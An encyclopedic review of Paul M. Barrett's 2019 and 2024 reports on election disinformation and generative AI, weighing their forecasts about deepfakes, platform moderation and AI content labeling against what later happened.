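# Paul M. Barrett's reports on election disinformation and generative AI, 2019 to 2024

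## The 2019 report: its forecasts about deepfakes and the 2020 election

Paul M. Barrett is an American writer and former journalist. As deputy director of New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights, which is part of the Stern business school, he wrote two reports on elections and online deception. *Disinformation and the 2020 Election* came out in September 2019, fourteen months before Donald Trump ran for re-election against Joe Biden. *Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections*, which Barrett wrote with Justin Hendrix and Cecely Richard-Carvajal, followed in February 2024. Both make predictions about AI-generated content and advise technology companies.

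Barrett had previously been a writer and editor at Bloomberg Businessweek, according to BloombergQuint's *Should Twitter, Facebook and Others Delete Provably Wrong Material*. By 2019 the Center had published three reports on online disinformation. Brazil's Senate had a Portuguese translation of the new report within three weeks. Its copy, Barrett's *Desinformação e as Eleições de 2020* (2019), also includes the English original.

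Barrett's work started from Russian activity in the 2016 presidential election. Staff of the Russian Internet Research Agency posed as Americans on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram. They bought divisive advertisements, often in rubles, and drew real Americans to rallies. In *How disinformation could sway the 2020 election*, an essay for general readers, Barrett wrote that the aim was to divide voters and help Trump. He defined disinformation as false or misleading content "intended to deceive or promote discord." Misinformation is the wider term, which Nunziato (2021) applied in a law review article to false information regardless of the speaker's intent.

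A deepfake is video, image or audio, made or altered with AI, that shows people saying or doing things they never said or did. A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI. The usual methods are speeding footage up, slowing it down, cropping it or moving it to a new context, according to Yamaoka-Enkerlin's *Disrupting Disinformation* (2020).

The best-known cheap fake of 2019 showed Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives. Someone slowed footage of a speech so that she seemed to slur her words drunkenly, and a conservative Facebook page called Politics WatchDog posted it. The clip drew more than three million views within days. Trump's lawyer Rudolph Giuliani shared it and later deleted the tweet. Trump tweeted a different clip, in which Fox Business Network had spliced moments from a press conference to make Pelosi appear to stammer. Stanford CIS noted that the doctored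 videos went viral even though The Washington Post had warned readers about them hours before either man posted.

### Eight predictions, one of them about AI

In his 2019 report, Barrett predicted that people would use deepfakes to show candidates saying and doing things they hadn't. He gave two reasons in an NPR interview, WDIY's *Troll Watch* (2019). Disinformation was shifting from text to images, and the software had become freely available, so anyone with a laptop and some coding ability could try to make a deepfake. Film studios had doctored footage for decades, but they needed skilled technicians, a lot of money and time.

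Barrett also explained how deepfakes are made. Deep-learning software, which learns patterns from examples, analyzes photographs and video of the target and footage of an actor performing the invented scene, then merges the two. A generative adversarial network then repeatedly finds and corrects flaws in the forgery until it is convincing. His main example was a satirical deepfake of Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, which two British artists posted in June 2019. The picture was persuasive, but the voice was not a close match.

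Barrett was surprised that no serious deepfake had yet appeared in American politics. He was concerned that one could appear too close to an election to be refuted. Danielle Keats Citron, a law professor, had asked members of Congress to imagine a deepfake of a candidate in a tight race, released the night before the vote. Citron and two co-authors added that people tend to trust what they see and hear more than what they read.

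Patrick Warren, an economist at Clemson University who studies social media, disagreed. "Deepfakes aren't necessary," he told Barrett, because many people look for material that confirms what they already believe and do not need it to be realistic. Barrett granted that this might be true of committed partisans, but thought a series of incriminating and seemingly genuine videos just before Election Day could still do more harm. Yet Barrett also said that a fake need not be highly polished to have an impact, according to *Instagram, WhatsApp, and Deepfakes May Threaten 2020 U.S. Presidential Election* (Abril, 2019). That remark supports Warren's argument, because forgers have less reason to use AI if crude fakes work.

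Barrett had stronger evidence for his prediction that Americans would produce more disinformation than foreigners, mostly on the political right but also on the left. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had classed 25% of election-related shares on Facebook and Twitter before the 2018 midterms as "junk news," five percentage points more than in 2016, and most of it came from American sources. However, political scientists at four universities found that Americans' consumption of fake news websites had fallen by about 75% between the 2016 and 2018 campaigns. Barrett took some encouragement from that, but expected a presidential race to attract far more manipulation than a midterm. Domestic disinformation was also harder to act against because the First Amendment protects most political speech by citizens, including much that misleads, whereas foreign interference in a US election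 is illegal.

Barrett expected Russia to interfere again and thought Iran and China might join it. He had concrete evidence for Iran, because in May 2019 the security firm FireEye had exposed a network of fake American personas that promoted Iranian positions and placed letters in US newspapers. Some of the personas impersonated real Republican candidates. For China, he cited the trade war as a motive and the opinions of two former officials and advisers, but no comparable operation aimed at American voters.

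Barrett predicted that Instagram would become the preferred platform for memes, short captions set on pictures. Researchers working for the Senate Intelligence Committee had counted 187 million user engagements with Internet Research Agency material on Instagram from 2015 through 2018, against 77 million on Facebook and 73 million on Twitter, though they acknowledged that paid "click farms" might account for some of the Instagram total. Barrett was more guarded in his prediction about WhatsApp, the encrypted messaging service. Campaigns in Brazil and India had used it to spread falsehoods to large groups, but it had fewer than 60 million adult users in the United States, and most of them wrote to one person or a few at a time.

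He also expected private firms to sell disinformation. Jigsaw, a think tank affiliated with Google, had tested the Russian market by buying a two-week campaign against a dummy website for $250. Facebook had removed 265 accounts, pages, groups and events belonging to the Archimedes Group, an Israeli consultancy that had allegedly spent $812,000 on advertising there while its staff posed as locals, mainly in African countries.

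Barrett predicted that voter suppression, the practice of keeping selected people from the polls, would move further online. Before the 2018 midterms, some Twitter users had falsely claimed that citizens could vote by text message, and Facebook said it had removed 45,000 pieces of suppression content.

The last prediction was that foreign operatives might lure Americans to real rallies. In May 2016 Russians posing as local activists had organized opposing pro-Muslim and anti-Muslim demonstrations in Houston. The prediction had nothing to do with AI, but Common Dreams' *New Report Warns of Deepfakes and Social Media Disinformation Campaigns* (2019) combined it with the prediction about deepfakes and presented the rallies as a result of them.

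Deepfakes take up about a page and a half of the report's eight-page chapter on threats, and one of its nine recommendations. The press emphasized them more, with WDIY, Common Dreams and Abril all mentioning deepfakes in their headlines.

### What Barrett asked of the platforms

The nine recommendations to social media companies were these:

1. Detect and remove deepfake videos.
2. Remove provably false content in general.
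3. Hire a senior official to oversee content.
4. Deal with disinformation on Instagram.
5. Limit WhatsApp users to forwarding content to one chat group at a time.
6. Prepare for false content from for-profit firms.
7. Support bills in Congress to regulate political advertising and punish voter suppression.
8. Cooperate across the industry, so that when one company removes abusive accounts the others remove affiliated ones.
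9. Teach users to recognize false content, in a more direct and sustained way.

Barrett preferred action by the platforms to a bill that would have made it a crime to produce deepfakes without disclosure, because he thought government enforcement risked censorship. He wanted the platforms to improve their AI screening, add human review and remove deepfakes before they did much damage. He warned that deepfakes could harm candidates and also create a liar's dividend, the advantage a dishonest public figure gains by dismissing real footage as fake. Removing deepfakes does little about the liar's dividend, since the dismissed footage is genuine.

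The second, much broader recommendation was that platforms delete provably false content from feeds, search results and recommendations. Barrett defines this as content whose claims evidence can show to be untrue. An article headed "The Sandy Hook Massacre Was Staged," about the 2012 school shooting, would qualify, but one calling journalists the enemy of the people would not, because nobody can prove it false, however misleading it is. Platforms would keep a marked copy of deleted content in a separate archive, where researchers and ordinary users could read it but not share it. Users who thought a deletion was mistaken could appeal, and the archived copy would be the basis for review.

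This went against the companies' usual practice. Their executives did not want to be "arbiters of the truth," and the companies generally made false posts less visible instead of deleting them. Facebook labeled such posts and reduced their prominence by 80%, as it did with the slowed Pelosi video. YouTube deleted that video, and Twitter left it up. YouTube had also begun removing videos that denied the Sandy Hook shooting, but it kept videos claiming that the moon landings were staged and merely stopped recommending them. Barrett saw "no obvious principle" behind such distinctions. Zakrzewski (2019), in the Washington Post newsletter *The Technology 202*, called removal a major shift for the industry.

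In a March 2019 report for the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, Barrett had already answered the objection that platforms should not be arbiters of truth. He argued that platforms judge content whenever their algorithms rank it, and that the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. Both points are sound, but they show only that a company may remove falsehoods, not that it can do so fairly across a billion posts a day. BloombergQuint raised that doubt about the March report, citing the conservative columnist David French.

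Barrett proposed the content official partly to address inconsistency. Responsibility for content was scattered among separate teams, and he wanted one person to take charge and report directly to the chief executive or chief operating officer. He suggested an experienced editor or news executive.

Barrett proposed that WhatsApp let users forward a message to only one group at a time, which would limit each forward to 256 people. Users could once forward a message to 256 groups of up to 256 members each, reaching as many as 65,536 people at once. WhatsApp had since cut the limit to five groups, or 1,280 people, and Facebook, its owner, said the volume of forwarding had dropped by 25%. Recipients could still forward the message themselves, so a one-group limit would slow a rumor but not stop it.

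The Honest Ads Act, the main advertising bill, would have extended the disclosure rules for print and broadcast political ads to online ones. Barrett told The Hill that he did not think it had much chance in the Senate (*Report highlights Instagram, deepfake videos as key disinformation threats in 2020 elections*).

### The charge of political bias

Three days after publication, the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters accused Barrett of blaming "all facets of the right" while forgiving the left. In *NYU Study* (2019), NewsBusters also claimed that he defined all disinformation as provably false content and wanted all of it removed. This was a misreading, because Barrett treated provably false content as a narrower category and wanted only that removed. NewsBusters also had an interest in the dispute, since it appears on the Oxford list of junk news sources used in one of the studies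 Barrett cited.

Barrett also described a scheme on the Democratic side, during the December 2017 special election for a US Senate seat in Alabama. Activists set up a Facebook page and Twitter account called "Dry Alabama," which appeared to be the work of Baptist teetotalers who supported the Republican, Roy Moore, and wanted a statewide ban on alcohol. The activists wanted to put off moderate, business-minded Republicans. One of them, Matt Osborne, called it a "false flag operation" and said the idea came from studying the Russians. The Democrat, Doug Jones, won, and by all accounts had not known of the scheme. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had helped fund the activity. He apologized and said he had been unaware of the tactics.

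One participant, Jonathon Morgan, ran New Knowledge, a firm that had helped write the Senate committee's study of Russian activity. His involvement was embarrassing for Barrett, whose Instagram figures came from that study. Barrett disclosed the connection. Morgan said he had acted as a researcher and had not meant to affect the result.

NewsBusters was right that Barrett expected more disinformation from conservatives. He based this on academic studies of what users shared, whose results depend on which outlets the researchers counted as junk. The Alabama case shows that Democrats used the same methods, but one case is not enough to show which side used them more.

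### What happened in 2020

Several platforms changed their rules before the vote. In January 2020 Facebook announced that it would remove AI-made videos likely to mislead viewers into thinking someone had said words they never said. The rule exempted satire and did not cover cheap fakes, so the Pelosi video would have stayed up. In February Twitter announced that it would label deceptive manipulated media, whether or not AI was involved, and remove items likely to cause serious harm. In April WhatsApp began allowing messages that had already passed through a chain of five or more chats to be forwarded to only one chat at a time. Barrett had proposed the same limit, but WhatsApp applied it only to the most heavily forwarded messages.

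The deepfake that commentators had feared never appeared, and people spread falsehoods with much simpler material. *The 2020 Election Integrity Partnership* (2020), a post on the law blog Balkinization about a research coalition that tracked election falsehoods, describes how people could clip and edit livestreamed footage and present it as evidence for a story they had chosen. Fact-checkers struggled to trace such clips to their source. This fits Warren's view better than Barrett's. In 2024, Barrett and his co-authors ranked the spread of falsehoods on social media above generative AI as a risk.

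Barrett was clearly right about domestic disinformation. Hybrid CoE (2021), a European center that studies hybrid threats, attributed the new digital threats in 2020 to American users who spread claims of a "stolen election." *The Long Fuse*, the final report of the Election Integrity Partnership coalition, presents the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol as the culmination of months of online falsehoods about the election. According to a German Marshall Fund study summarized by the Social Science Research Council, Facebook users' engagement with outlets that passed disinformation off as journalism had risen 102% since the same period in 2016. That figure measures engagement with whole outlets, so it does not show how many false stories people read.

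Barrett's forecasts about foreign interference varied in accuracy. Good Authority's *How foreign influence efforts are targeting journalists* (2020) reported that US officials blamed Iran for threatening emails to Democratic voters, whereas Barrett had described fake social media personas. In a joint assessment published in March 2021, the US intelligence agencies concluded that Russia had worked against Biden and Iran against Trump, and that China had considered trying to influence the result but had not gone ahead. Barrett's evidence had been weakest for China.

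Barrett correctly predicted that online deception would bring people onto the streets, but he expected it to come from abroad. Russians did try to recruit unwitting Americans to stir up protest, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy research described in The Fulcrum's *Disinformation in 2020* (2020). The crowd that mattered most, however, gathered at the Capitol over a falsehood that Americans had spread themselves.

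Voter suppression also continued. In the last days of the campaign, NPR reported that disinformation was flooding Black and Latino voters, and the Open Technology Institute (2021) later cited that coverage to Congress. *Digital Disinformation and Vote Suppression* (2020), from the Brennan Center, pointed out that last-minute changes to voting procedures during the pandemic had given deceivers an opening, one that nobody could have predicted in 2019. The remaining forecasts are harder to judge. Barrett wrote only that WhatsApp "may" carry false content, and he did not say how much activity by for-profit firms would confirm his forecast about them. Testing the Instagram claim would require engagement counts like those the Senate's researchers had for the earlier period.

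No major platform adopted the general rule on provably false content. According to PBS's *Social media platforms face ongoing struggle to combat disinformation*, Facebook and Twitter relied heavily on warning labels around the vote. Twitter also made some labeled posts harder to share, and Facebook took down a network of pages tied to the "stop the steal" slogan. Labels alone rarely stopped a falsehood that had gone viral, according to *The 2020 Election Integrity Partnership*, which suggests combining them with penalties for repeat offenders. That supports Barrett's complaint about labeling but not necessarily his remedy, since a penalty applies to the account and can leave the post in place. In 2022 the Center published another report on the subject, blaming Meta, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube for amplifying false claims of election fraud. By then its researchers were asking above all for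 more consistent and transparent policies, according to Axios' *Report blames social media for boosting stolen-election lies* (2022).

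## The 2024 report: why it ranked social media above generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by early 2024 much of the worry about elections had moved to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video from written prompts. About two billion people in more than 50 countries were due to vote that year. In *Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections*, Barrett, Hendrix and Richard-Carvajal (2024) argued that the leading technological threat was the distribution of false, hateful and violent content on the major social media platforms, not its creation with AI, though they found it "tempting to fixate" on the new technology. Hendrix edits Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication on technology and democracy, and Richard-Carvajal was a fellow at Barrett's Center.

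They described seven risks to the US elections:

1. Platforms were retreating from their commitments to protect elections.
2. Generative AI was making deception easier.
3. Donald Trump and some of his supporters were degrading political debate online.
4. Election workers and other officials faced harassment and threats.
5. Conservative activists were trying to have Democratic voters purged from the rolls.
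6. Republican politicians and their allies were attacking researchers who study misinformation.
7. China, Russia and Iran might interfere.

Barrett and his co-authors ranked only the first item, social media. They called the AI threats "nascent" and gave them about a page. Chowdhury (2024), in *Social Media Bigger Threat To Elections In 2024 Than AI*, treated the report's order as a full ranking and called AI the second biggest threat.

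The ranking rests largely on risks that have little to do with AI. Trump needed only a social media account to spread the claim that he had won in 2020. Barrett and his co-authors argued that Trump and his supporters had created an online climate that led to threats to election workers, challenges to voter registrations and attacks on researchers. Jena Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, told them that a polling-place mistake nobody would have noticed in 2016 now made the front page and set off a series of threats.

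The Integrity Institute's *Don’t Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* takes a similar view, comparing generative AI to an accelerant on fires that were already burning on social media platforms.

### The platforms' retreat

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. By spring 2023 he had fired 6,000 people, or 80% of the staff. That September he said of the elections team, "Yeah, they're gone." A senior executive who had stayed told Barrett and colleagues that X had stepped back from policing election falsehoods because "we don't want to make those decisions." The executive thought Community Notes, a program that lets certain users add comments to misleading posts, was an adequate substitute. Outside analysts had pointed out that only a small percentage of those comments became public.

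Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had an elections team of more than 300 people around the 2020 vote, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, met the team's leaders regularly. By the November 2022 midterms, the team had shrunk to 60 and the meetings had stopped. Barrett and his co-authors linked the cut to company-wide layoffs of 21,000 people and attributed the industry's retreat mainly to falling advertising revenue. But their source for the cut is a New York Times article from June 2022, months before Meta's mass layoffs began, so the layoffs cannot explain it.

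Meta replied that many employees without "elections" in their job titles still worked on elections. The company also said it had about 40,000 people working on safety and security, according to Fortune (2023). That figure covers far more than elections, so it does not show whether election work had shrunk.

YouTube had removed tens of thousands of videos claiming that the 2020 election was illegitimate. It stopped in 2023, though it still denied such videos advertising revenue. Meta began to allow political ads that questioned the 2020 result, and Trump's campaign ran one on Facebook that August. Meta, YouTube and X had all restored Trump's accounts by then. Daniel Kreiss and Bridget Barrett (2023), in *Platforms are Abandoning U.S. Democracy*, judged content moderation to be "more like 2016 than 2020." They acknowledged that YouTube had relaxed only its rules about past elections and kept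 those for the 2024 vote, but they worried that people who are told the last election was stolen would be more likely to distrust the next one. Meta, X and YouTube had together rolled back 17 policies against hate speech and misinformation, according to Free Press' *Can Social-Media Companies Safeguard the 2024 Election Against Misinformation?* (2024).

Two former Twitter employees described the retreat. Yoel Roth led trust and safety, the department that writes and enforces content rules, until he resigned in the fall of 2022. He then advised other social media companies and said he had watched the cuts spread to them. These companies had built election teams after public outrage in 2017 over Russian interference, and Roth called the jobs they were now eliminating "load-bearing infrastructure." He thought Musk's example had made cuts easier to justify elsewhere, and that executives had "no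 air cover" for keeping the teams because all the pressure was to cut. Anika Collier Navaroli, a content policy expert at Twitter until 2021 and then at the streaming service Twitch, compared the industry's readiness with what it had been before 2016, "before anybody staffed up."

Roth had reason to resent Musk, who had publicly accused him of trying to silence conservatives. Roth then received death threats and moved his family out of their home. The evidence for the staff cuts and rule changes does not depend on his word, but the account of how the cuts spread from company to company relies largely on what he and Navaroli observed.

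Emma Steiner of Common Cause, a nonpartisan watchdog, said that her organization no longer knew whom to contact at some platforms in an emergency. Meta reported that in July 2023 the federal government stopped sharing information with it about foreign election interference. Barrett and his co-authors attributed this pause to the Republican campaign against misinformation research.

The report's best evidence of how many falsehoods get through is a test from 2022; staffing and rules are evidence only of a company's effort. The advocacy group Global Witness and a team at New York University submitted 20 false election ads, including some with the wrong voting dates, to each of three platforms. TikTok approved 18 of them, Facebook seven and YouTube none. TikTok called the test outdated. With no earlier round for comparison, the test cannot show that any platform had become worse, and TikTok's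 poor result was not part of a retreat from stricter practice.

In the Center's December 2023 survey of 1,104 likely voters, about 34% got most of their political news from social media, compared with 21% from cable television, the next most common single source. This helps explain why distribution mattered so much to the authors. Ranking social media as the greatest threat was the authors' own judgment. The published survey results cover news habits, divisiveness and confidence in spotting false news, and do not compare social media with AI. The First Amendment Coalition later summarized press coverage of the report as if the ranking came from the survey.

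### The warning about generative AI

Barrett and his co-authors still expected AI to do harm. It had made convincing fakes cheaper and easier to produce, so people with few resources could mislead voters about a candidate or about how to vote. In June 2023 the presidential campaign of Florida governor Ron DeSantis circulated fake images of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the former federal health official whom many Trump supporters revile. Two months earlier the Republican National Committee had promoted an AI-generated video of a dystopian future under a re-elected Joe Biden. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended a developer who had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a long-shot Democratic candidate.

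These examples differ in how deceptive they were. The Republican committee disclosed that its video was AI-generated, and the developer wanted the chatbot to help Phillips. Only the DeSantis campaign passed off an invented event as real.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 49 websites carrying false articles written by AI in May 2023 and more than 600 that December. The sites had names such as iBusiness Day and Ireland Top News, and often mixed real reports with fabricated ones. Some operators had political aims, while others only wanted advertising revenue. The increase shows that filling a website had become cheap, but the count doesn't measure how many people read the sites.

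AI could also do damage without fooling anyone. Barrett and his co-authors warned that it might already be eroding trust in true information about politics, which could make election results seem less legitimate and lead some people not to vote. Trump had tried to discredit ads showing his past gaffes by falsely claiming that the footage was AI-generated. This was the liar's dividend that Barrett had warned of in 2019, and AI tools were now common enough to make such claims plausible. The confusion has continued. Mother Jones' *AI Fakes Spread Disinformation. Is the Distrust They Create Even Worse?* (2026) describes Facebook users who could not decide whether a fake photo of Representative Ilhan Omar was real.

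Foreign governments were another concern. Russian operatives were experimenting with generative AI to imitate legitimate news coverage, according to Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, which tracks state-backed operations. Clint Watts, the center's head, told Barrett and his co-authors that as of December 2023 the Russians had not yet stepped up their activity against the US election. If they tried an "October surprise," a damaging story released just before the vote, he thought they would probably make a deepfake video with technology not yet on the market, so fact-checkers would have little experience with such fakes.

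But Watts was describing a possibility, and most of the recent operations in the report were simpler. Meta had removed a network of 4,789 Chinese accounts. Many of them appeared to copy and paste partisan posts that real Americans had written on X, so their operators would have had little need for AI to write new ones.

### Nyhan's doubt and Farid's reply

In August 2023, Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told The Economist that there was still "not one convincing case of a deepfake making any difference whatsoever in politics."

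Hany Farid, a computer scientist and digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought such skeptics were looking at "where we are today, not where we are going." He said fake images had gone viral during the conflict in the Middle East but not during the war in Ukraine two years earlier. His research had found that people often could not tell AI-generated faces from real ones and that many found the artificial faces especially trustworthy.

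Farid's evidence is about how good and how common the fakes had become, but Nyhan was asking whether they affected politics. A more realistic fake has no effect on an election if the people who believe it had already made up their minds, as the economist Patrick Warren had told Barrett in 2019. Farid's work does count against the claim that voters are too savvy to be fooled. Nearly nine in ten respondents to the Center's survey were at least somewhat confident that they could spot false news, but the survey did not test whether they could, and Farid's experiments suggest that many would fail to tell fake faces from real ones.

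Barrett was right about the direction of the technology. The Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026) reported that the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released an AI-generated video of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, reading his old tweets aloud in what sounded like his voice.

Barrett and his co-authors took a position between the two men. They noted that the United States had not held a national election since ChatGPT's release, so the lack of a convincing American case proved little, and they expected the incentive to use AI for disruption to be much greater in 2024. They agreed with Farid about where the technology was going, but did not think it would overtake social media as a threat that year.

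In March 2024, *AI Isn’t Our Election Safety Problem, Disinformation Is* (Barrett and Hendrix, 2024) repeated the argument for readers of TIME. This time Barrett and Hendrix began with AI and had a new example. A consultant working for one of Biden's rivals had admitted commissioning a robocall that imitated Biden's voice with AI, meant to discourage thousands of people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. They still called AI "far from the whole story," because social media makes artificial disinformation more dangerous. The robocall does not fit that argument well, because it reached voters by telephone and better moderation on Facebook or X would not have stopped it.

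A week earlier, *The Threat to the Election Posed by Elon Musk's X* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, had made the argument about distribution without mentioning AI. It drew on the columnist David French, who had described X as the main way many right-wing figures reached the public.

### The Slovak recording

A month after Nyhan's remark, events in Slovakia seemed to many observers to refute it. The election on September 30, 2023 set Robert Fico's party, Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, against the pro-European Progressive Slovakia, led by Michal Šimečka. Two days before the vote, a recording appeared in which Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the election with Monika Tódová, a well-known journalist. The scheme included buying votes from the Roma minority, according to Savoia of the Alliance for Securing Democracy. Šimečka and Tódová both quickly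 denied that the conversation took place.

Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reconstructed how the recording spread on September 28:

- **After 10 a.m.:** Someone created the file, according to its metadata.
- **12:05 p.m.:** Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, forwarded it to his public channel on the messaging app Telegram. He had it from a hidden account, where the trail ends.
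- **About 3 p.m.:** Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on two Facebook accounts.
- **3:45 p.m.:** Fact-checkers at the news agency Agence France-Presse began to examine it.
- **About 4 p.m.:** The police published a warning about AI-generated videos and recordings.
- **Shortly before 10 p.m.:** The fact-checkers published their finding that the conversation was not authentic. Facebook labeled the clip as false the same day.

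One of the fact-checkers put the total at more than 100,000 views, about half of them through Marček's posts.

Barrett and his co-authors thought two rules had helped the forgers. Slovakia bars the media from discussing election developments in the last two days of a campaign, which made the clip harder to debunk. Facebook banned certain manipulated videos but not manipulated audio.

Kőváry Sólymos' timeline suggests that these gaps mattered less than the report implies. The denials, the police warning and the fact-check all came before the vote, despite the moratorium. The clip was technically a video, with poor-quality sound and subtitles over a still picture, and Facebook's fact-checking system covered it. However, the clip was labelled but not removed, and Marček's post was still up in November.

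Fico won, became prime minister and promptly cut off military aid to Ukraine. Barrett and his co-authors reported this right after describing the clip, but did not claim that the clip had caused his win. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) did make that claim, and its subtitle said the video had "swung" the election.

The most careful study of the case, *Beyond the deepfake hype* (de Nadal and Jančárik, 2024), calls that reading reductive. Part of the evidence for that reading was that Šimečka had led in the exit polls and then lost. De Nadal and Jančárik suspect that distrustful Fico supporters had refused to talk to pollsters. Moreover, exit polls question people who have already voted, so their answers would already reflect any effect of a recording released two days earlier. The gap between the exit polls and the result is therefore a sign of polling error rather than of the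 recording's influence.

De Nadal and Jančárik also point to conditions that favored Fico regardless of the clip. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010, and almost four in five Slovaks regarded Russia as their traditional Slavic brother. Only 18% trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. But the same conditions could have made the clip more effective, because people who already suspect fraud are more likely to believe a recording that appears to prove it. De Nadal and Jančárik do not rule out an effect, partly because what circulates on encrypted messaging apps is hard to measure. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* goes further and argues that the clip played a key part in bringing disenchanted voters to the polls, though it calls its analysis speculative.

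The Slovak case is therefore not the convincing one Nyhan was asking for. It better supports the report's emphasis on distribution, because the clip reached most of its known audience after a politician posted it on Facebook. But the clip first appeared on Telegram, which was not among the major platforms whose retreat Barrett and his co-authors had documented.

### India

India was to vote in April and May 2024, and the authors saw AI as an addition to the country's existing system for spreading political messages. The ruling Hindu nationalist party, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), had about 150,000 workers promoting its message, mainly on WhatsApp, which had half a billion Indian users. The Washington Post had found that the party was sending voters false stories about Muslims murdering Hindus.

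Deepfakes were already appearing in Indian state elections. Karen Rebelo, deputy editor of the Indian fact-checking service BOOM, told Barrett and his co-authors that the BJP and its rival, the Indian National Congress, had both apparently used cloned voices to spread disinformation in a race in Madhya Pradesh. In Telangana, the governing party, the Bharat Rashtra Samithi, complained about Congress deepfakes of its leader, K. Chandrashekar Rao. Barrett and his co-authors mistakenly attributed the complaint to the BJP and called Rao the BJP's president.

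## What the 2024 report asked of AI firms and platforms, and what they did

The 2024 report ended with ten recommendations, five for technology companies and five for governments. Barrett and his colleagues called them "modest steps" and acknowledged that similar proposals from their Center had led to little tangible improvement. Only one of the ten was about generative AI. In it, they mainly asked the industry to label all AI-generated content, adopt common labeling standards, and create a clearinghouse for identifying deceptive material. Several companies had announced labeling plans shortly before, so Barrett and his colleagues were partly asking them to follow through.

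### Labels

The labeling request covered text, audio and images. Barrett and his co-authors praised Meta's promise, made that month, to label AI-generated images automatically. Meta started adding the label "Made with AI" in May 2024. Photographers complained that it appeared on real pictures they had only retouched, and in July Meta changed it to "AI info."

On May 9, 2024, TikTok began labeling uploads made with other companies' AI tools, according to the marketing company Make Influence. YouTube told creators in March 2024 to disclose realistic AI-made scenes. It relied mainly on their honesty until 2026, when it began labeling some undisclosed photorealistic content on its own, as Satish M reported in *AI Labels Everywhere* (2026).

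Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested the labels in October 2025. Its staff published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labeled 169 of them. Pinterest did best, labeling 55%. TikTok labeled only videos from its own tool, and Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators.

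In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved, although Barrett and his co-authors had praised the promise made by its owner, Meta. The material was fairly easy to label, because it came from large companies that had promised to make their output identifiable.

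Text is harder to label because a copied sentence carries no file data. Google's SynthID slightly shifts a model's choices among likely words, which leaves a statistical pattern that software can detect. When Google extended SynthID to text in May 2024, CyberScoop reported that experts considered such watermarks immature and easy to bypass. In August 2026, when European law began to require such marks, Anthropic explained how it would mark text from its Claude models, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

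### Content credentials

The second request was for all platforms to adopt the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Adobe co-founded it, according to the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*. The standard attaches a signed record, called content credentials, to a file:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator records how it made or changed the file.
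2. The software computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and signs the record with a cryptographic key.
3. Each later program that supports the standard adds its own signed entry.
4. A platform checks the signatures and computes the hash again. If someone has changed the file without updating the record, the hashes do not match.

A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and most distribution systems strip the record out during upload, according to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026*. In a test that PodcastVideos summarized, The Washington Post uploaded one AI-generated video to eight platforms. Most of them removed or ignored the record, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was artificial, in a notice that was hard to find.

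Users may not see a record even if it survives. Andy Parsons, who works on the standard at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. Companies also mark files in different ways. Meta's image generator uses a property developed by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Instagram recognized some of these images in the March audit, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything made with OpenAI's models, so the method can work when the generator and the platform use the same system.

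Membership did grow, as Barrett and his co-authors had hoped. OpenAI joined the coalition's steering committee in May 2024, and Meta and Amazon followed that September. Barrett and his co-authors had also asked hardware makers to build credentials into their devices, and Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in August 2025, adds them to photographs. Signing files in the camera could help reduce the liar's dividend, because a politician would find it harder to dismiss footage that has an intact record. But a credential shows where a file came from, not whether its caption is true, so a genuine photograph of a riot would pass the check even if the caption named the wrong country.

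### The clearinghouse and the Munich accord

The third request was for a clearinghouse modeled on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. Its members share hashes of terrorist images and videos, so when one company identifies a video, the others can look for copies on their own services and decide what to do with them. The model does not transfer easily to elections, because matching hashes can find copies of a fake speech but can't show whether a voter who posts one is mocking it or passing it off as real.

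The companies came closest to meeting this request with a pledge in the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, announced at the Munich Security Conference on February 16, 2024. Twenty companies signed at first, including Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, according to PBS. The total later reached 27, according to the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*. *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (Bond, 2024) reports that the accord covered images, video and audio that could deceive voters about candidates, election officials or the voting process. Barrett and his co-authors had also wanted labels on text.

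The signatories made eight pledges. They would develop tools to prevent deceptive content, assess their models for risks, detect deceptive content on their platforms, and respond to it. They would also share methods and technical signals with one another, publish their policies, consult outside experts, and educate voters. Nora Benavidez of the advocacy group Free Press objected that technology would not be enough without human review and enforcement, Common Dreams reported. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable."

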